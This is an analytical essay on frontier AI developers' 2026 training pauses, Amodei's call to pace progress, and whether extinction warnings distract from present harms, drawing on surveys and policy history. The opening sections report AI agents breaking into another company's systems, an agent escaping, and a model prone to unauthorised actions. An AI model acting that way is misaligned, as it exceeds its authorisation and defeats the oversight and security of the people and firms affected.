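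### OpenAI's pauses and the Astra models

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* likewise links the pause to the July incident.

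OpenAI paused again in September after another agent escaped. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models and restricted their use of outside tools. OpenAI later complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers had similar standards. It has not quantified the pause's effect, but a delay of several weeks matters when competitors are only a few months apart.

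The incidents are enough to explain both pauses, just as an airline grounds its planes after an unexplained accident without needing a theory about the far future. A belief that AI could one day escape human control may have made OpenAI's pauses longer, but nobody outside the company can tell.

On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, under its own framework for deciding what safeguards its models need. It began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI gave up some sales to security specialists but kept nearly all its other sales. Its framework, the danger of cyberattacks and the threat of lawsuits all gave it reason to limit the release.

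OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but was also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI lost the sales from a new flagship model less than a week after Anthropic had released one. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, since customers would have to pay for the damage or sue OpenAI for it. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a reputation for caution was especially useful.

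Other developers had similar problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, that became public between July and September. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore had a financial reason to be careful and to want its competitors to be careful too.

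### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory government testing of advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking strict rules to protect its own position. On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up.

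He gave two reasons. AI had been progressing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the July incident had convinced him that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

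These fears are about the coming year, so people can check the forecast by September 2027. Amodei connects them to a longer vision in which AI cures most major diseases and creates abundance, but his case for slowing down in 2026 does not depend on that vision.

He also explained why he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them about dangerous AI. Today's models have the faults that researchers need to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly advises developers to move quickly at first and slow down once they have a system worth studying.

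Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some such agreements would need government support because they are legally difficult.
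3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step alone, which was to accept evaluators. It would limit its pace only if others did too. Mowshowitz read its October prospectus the same way, concluding that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

Altman agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

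In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) quotes Trump, who rejected a slowdown, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Mills also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, does not believe anyone can safely keep making AI more powerful and thinks the leading companies should stop using their computing power to do so.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The company told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

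The release of Opus 5.5 did not break any promise. Anthropic must have nearly finished the model when Amodei published his essay, and he had written that pacing did not mean halting and that progress would still seem fast. But this also means nothing in the essay would have delayed the release. Its argument was serious, but it required little sacrifice from Anthropic in September.

Even the promise about evaluators proved hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz says developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. The access was still useful. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, which was calling for slower progress. In November, METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had been a year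 earlier.

### What Anthropic did alone in November

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic went beyond its September commitments. Amodei announced that it had put off training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

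Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei described such delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. However, Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay does not affect models already on sale, and Anthropic released updated versions of two of its best models on 9 November.

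A six-week delay is substantial in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to the Russian magazine *Profile*, Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding about $260 billion to its value. Investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt the company, though the announcement may not have caused the rise. Tech Trenches points out that a major share index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced many funds to buy its shares. Investors also already knew about a delay, because Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. It had warned that this could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

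Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original timetable and cannot check when training starts. The author still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Protecting the weights is a good commercial reason for the delay. Anyone who stole them would have a model worth billions of dollars, so a company unconcerned about human extinction might also have waited. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests that the danger of theft was real.

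Some of Anthropic's other measures are harder to explain by profit. It is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security, including people from the teams that make its models more capable. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies, so the rule may be loose. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is a fair indication of how much more Anthropic is willing to do if its competitors have to do it too.

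Anthropic made these decisions nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, so the policy change did not rule out slowing down. But under the original policy, a model's abilities and the state of its safeguards were supposed to trigger a pause, whereas the company's leaders now choose when to delay and resume.

The last column of the table gives reasons that would probably have been enough without a long-term vision.

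| Decision | What the developer lost | Costly choice? | Sufficient commercial or security reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages (2019) | Very little, as it had no product | No | Yes: spam and fake news |
| Anthropic withholds Claude (2022) | Probably billions of dollars and an early lead | Yes | None that is clear |
| OpenAI hurries GPT-4o's safety tests (2024) | Nothing | No | Yes: competition with Google |
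| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | Nothing | No | Yes: competition |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (February to June 2026) | Much of a lead of several months | Yes | Yes: cyberattacks and lawsuits |
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September 2026) | Weeks of work on its best models | Yes | Yes: security failures |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities (September 2026) | Some sales to specialists | Slightly | Yes: cyberattacks and lawsuits |
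| Anthropic promises to admit evaluators (September 2026) | Some secrecy | Slightly | Probably: the trust of regulators and customers |
| Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Nothing | No | Yes: revenue |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Sales of a new flagship model | Yes | Yes: an unreliable product |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses general releases (November 2026) | At least six weeks, partly recovered, and some sales | Yes | Yes: theft and misuse |
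| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait and moves staff to safety (November 2026) | Some speed in research | Yes, modestly | Partly: security and reputation |

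## Does talk of the far future draw attention from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their statement that stories about extinction "are not constructive". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that tales of superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

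This complaint combines three claims:

- Hearing about extinction makes the public less concerned about harms such as bias and fraud.
- Debating extinction uses up time that lawmakers would otherwise spend on those harms.
- AI companies talk about extinction on purpose, to keep attention off what they are doing now.

Any of these could be true without the others. A company might try to distract people and fail, and lawmakers might neglect present harms without anyone planning it. Promises of abundance could distract people too, but most of the research is about warnings of catastrophe.

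### Do warnings make the public care less?

The best evidence about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

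The table compares people who read the headlines about existential risk with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
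| | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | +0.11 | No |

The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Only the drop of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction claim. It did not recur in June, and the June figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. However, the June experiment was not an exact repeat, because half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American.

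Participants were already more worried about immediate harms, and the headlines did not change that. But they rated the impact of existential harm about as high as that of immediate harm, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Ratings like these are probably a rough guide to what people think.

Hoes and Gilardi designed the June experiment partly to replicate the earlier two. Other research suggests that warnings of extinction have little effect of any kind. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who talk about extinction may be wasting their time more than they are diverting public concern from present harms.

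The experiments added headlines to what people read without removing any news about present harms, so they cannot detect what happens when stories about extinction replace that news. If a newspaper has room for one AI story a day and gives five days a week to extinction, its readers will see two stories a week about bias or fraud instead of seven. They may care just as much about each story they read and still know less about the subject.

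The study also cannot show how talk of long-term risks affects budgets or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, treats the result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves the question open for funding and regulation. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

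### What did lawmakers spend their time on?

Displacement is more plausible in a legislature, where a committee that spends a week on one bill cannot spend it on another.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examined how stories about AI's risks might narrow the choices that governments consider. It closely compared three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto; and one from Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities.

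Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all describe the future as more or less settled unless people adopt their particular remedy. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants freedom from regulation, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev also point to similar assumptions in national policies, including those of Brazil and China, where existential risk plays little part. This suggests that a government can narrow its options even without warnings of extinction.

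Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Their evidence is three manifestos and a selection of policies, which cannot show what a legislature would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the stronger claim that political effort has concentrated on speculative future systems. His main American example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which mentioned civil rights and labour but, he argues, placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. He also says the British government built its AI taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, around extreme and hypothetical risks. Oldenburg and Papyshev, however, describe the institute as working on bias and misuse as well as loss of control.

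The main measures of the period covered both kinds of harm.

| Date | Measure | Severe or future risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order | Developers of the largest models must report safety tests | Guidance on discrimination and workers' rights |
| November 2023 | Declaration at the Bletchley summit in Britain | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Bias and privacy |
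| May 2024 | Colorado's AI law | None | Discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act takes effect in stages | Duties for the most capable general models | Bans on practices such as social scoring; duties for AI in hiring, credit and policing |
| September 2024 | California | Governor vetoes a bill on catastrophic harm | Governor signs bills on sexual deepfakes and digital copies of performers |
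| May 2025 | US Take It Down Act | None | Intimate images that people publish without consent, including AI fakes |
| September and October 2025 | California | Frontier developers must publish safety frameworks | Safeguards for users of companion chatbots |

O'Sullivan is right about the American order, but the EU AI Act does not fit his account well. Its highest fines, up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, are for banned practices such as social scoring. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3%.

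California is an even better test, because Governor Newsom decided on both kinds of law in the same month. The bill on catastrophic harm got far more publicity than the others and must have taken up a lot of legislators' time. Yet he vetoed it and signed more than a dozen other AI bills, mostly about existing uses. The legislature might have passed even more of these without the argument over catastrophe, but nobody has identified a bill that failed for that reason.

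If warnings of catastrophe kept present harms off the agenda, those harms should have gained attention in the years after the Bletchley summit, as governments grew tired of the warnings. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The Paris declaration gave more space to work and the environment, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

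President Trump had revoked Biden's order the month before, ending both the safety reports on large models and the guidance on discrimination. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses, mainly to reduce the burden on business. In both cases, policymakers put economic growth and national competition ahead of protections against present harms, and concern about extinction had little influence.

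### Do promises postpone present problems?

Trump's executive order on AI, which replaced Biden's, presents AI as a source of American leadership. This is closer to a promise than a warning, and there is good reason to expect promises to distract more from present harms. People who fear a technology usually want the government to watch the companies that make it, whereas people who expect it to solve everything can decide to wait.

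Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, calls waiting for AGI to solve present problems "generality debt". His example is climate change, where some experts are using more energy for AI in the hope that AGI will tell us how to stop the damage. A minister who believes this might put off efficiency rules for data centres, expecting AI to produce a better solution soon. If AGI comes late or cannot help, the pollution will already have happened.

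Salvaggio offers an argument but does not measure how often ministers think this way. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not settle the question either. The two researchers included headlines about AI's benefits, but tested the distraction claim using the headlines about existential risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism, although they say they take long-term risks seriously.

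### Do companies warn of danger on purpose?

Gebru and three co-authors made an early case against the companies in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the people who build AI systems, not the systems themselves, are responsible for present harms, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides this. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has similarly argued that those companies can use the prospect of AGI to answer almost any objection.

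O'Sullivan goes further and says the diversion is "neither accidental nor benign". He argues that warning of catastrophe lets executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investment and little regulation, while the public hears less about warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls, or about air pollution from Musk's AI company in a largely Black part of Memphis.

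O'Sullivan shows that executives can benefit from these warnings, but he mostly infers their intention from the benefit. The warnings could benefit executives and still be correct.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to this accusation and two related ones. These are that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, and that they want rules only large companies can meet. Alexander, a blogger who takes existential risk seriously, considers all three clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be very stupid.

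His evidence about outside experts comes mainly from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

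The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. On the general version of the question, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more.

People who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group tries to prevent this by obscuring the topic in its invitations and paying people to take part. The wording of the questions may also matter. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who expect doom.

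These are good reasons to doubt that the typical researcher sees a 10% chance of disaster, but they matter less for Alexander's argument. About 750 published researchers gave an answer that high, and by his account most people in the survey were academics with no company affiliation. Serious concern about extinction is therefore not confined to the companies.

It is harder to show that outsiders are as worried as insiders. The survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers, which now publish less at these venues. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than the people at frontier developers. That could be because company staff see more, or because people who expect such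 progress are keener to work at these companies.

The survey is also relevant to the claim that fear of extinction displaces other worries. Of the researchers who answered, 83% said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for very powerful AI with the wrong goals. A large majority (72%) wanted more safety research, while 34% wanted AI development to go faster and 34% wanted it to go slower.

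*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, found that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone who thinks he has a 10% chance of a heart attack may still worry most about his rent. Together, the surveys show that extinction is rarely foremost in researchers' minds, but that many of them take it seriously when someone brings it up.

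Alexander's point about the leaders' past is strongest for Amodei, who was discussing the danger of superintelligence with other worried people in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI and feared a race between developers. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account in which an adviser Amodei had hired presented ideas for avoiding such a race. According to the adviser, Greg Brockman, an OpenAI executive, kept asking how they would raise more money and win. At that meeting, at least, Brockman did not see talk of catastrophe as a way to win.

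Amodei's early warnings make it very unlikely that he invented the danger to sell Claude. But they do not show how Anthropic or anyone else uses the warnings now, because a sincere belief can become convenient later. Some insiders accept this. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in a series of video interviews with current and former AI company staff, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a developer pays her.

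People who leave AI companies have less to gain from warning about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. These costly choices are good evidence that employees believe the warnings, but not that their former bosses do.

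Warning of extinction would also be an odd way for companies to avoid scrutiny, since it invites legislators to investigate them. A critic can answer that rules for hypothetical models place no burden on companies today. That was a fair point in October 2023, when no known model had reached the computing threshold in Biden's order. It became weaker once the rules began to affect real products. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic harm.

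Their opposition to the bill is awkward for both sides. Companies that wanted strict rules to shut out smaller competitors would have had reason to support it. But O'Sullivan could say that OpenAI was willing to discuss catastrophe only until somebody proposed a law about it. This evidence suggests that commercial interests explain what some companies do about the danger better than they explain why those companies' leaders talk about it.

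Anthropic has told investors in its prospectus that its positions on safety hurt it politically. This is believable, even though such documents are usually cautious, because Trump firmly rejected a slowdown. A company that used warnings only as marketing would probably soften them once they annoyed the government. Promises of abundance, by contrast, please both investors and politicians, and they give a company a reason to ask for patience about pollution or lost jobs. Critics who suspect a deliberate distraction would do better to examine these promises than the warnings.

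By September 2026, many of the warnings about AI were no longer about the far future. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". They may be wrong about the dates, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems in July 2026. A legislator who responds to that break-in is addressing a present harm as well as a possible catastrophe.
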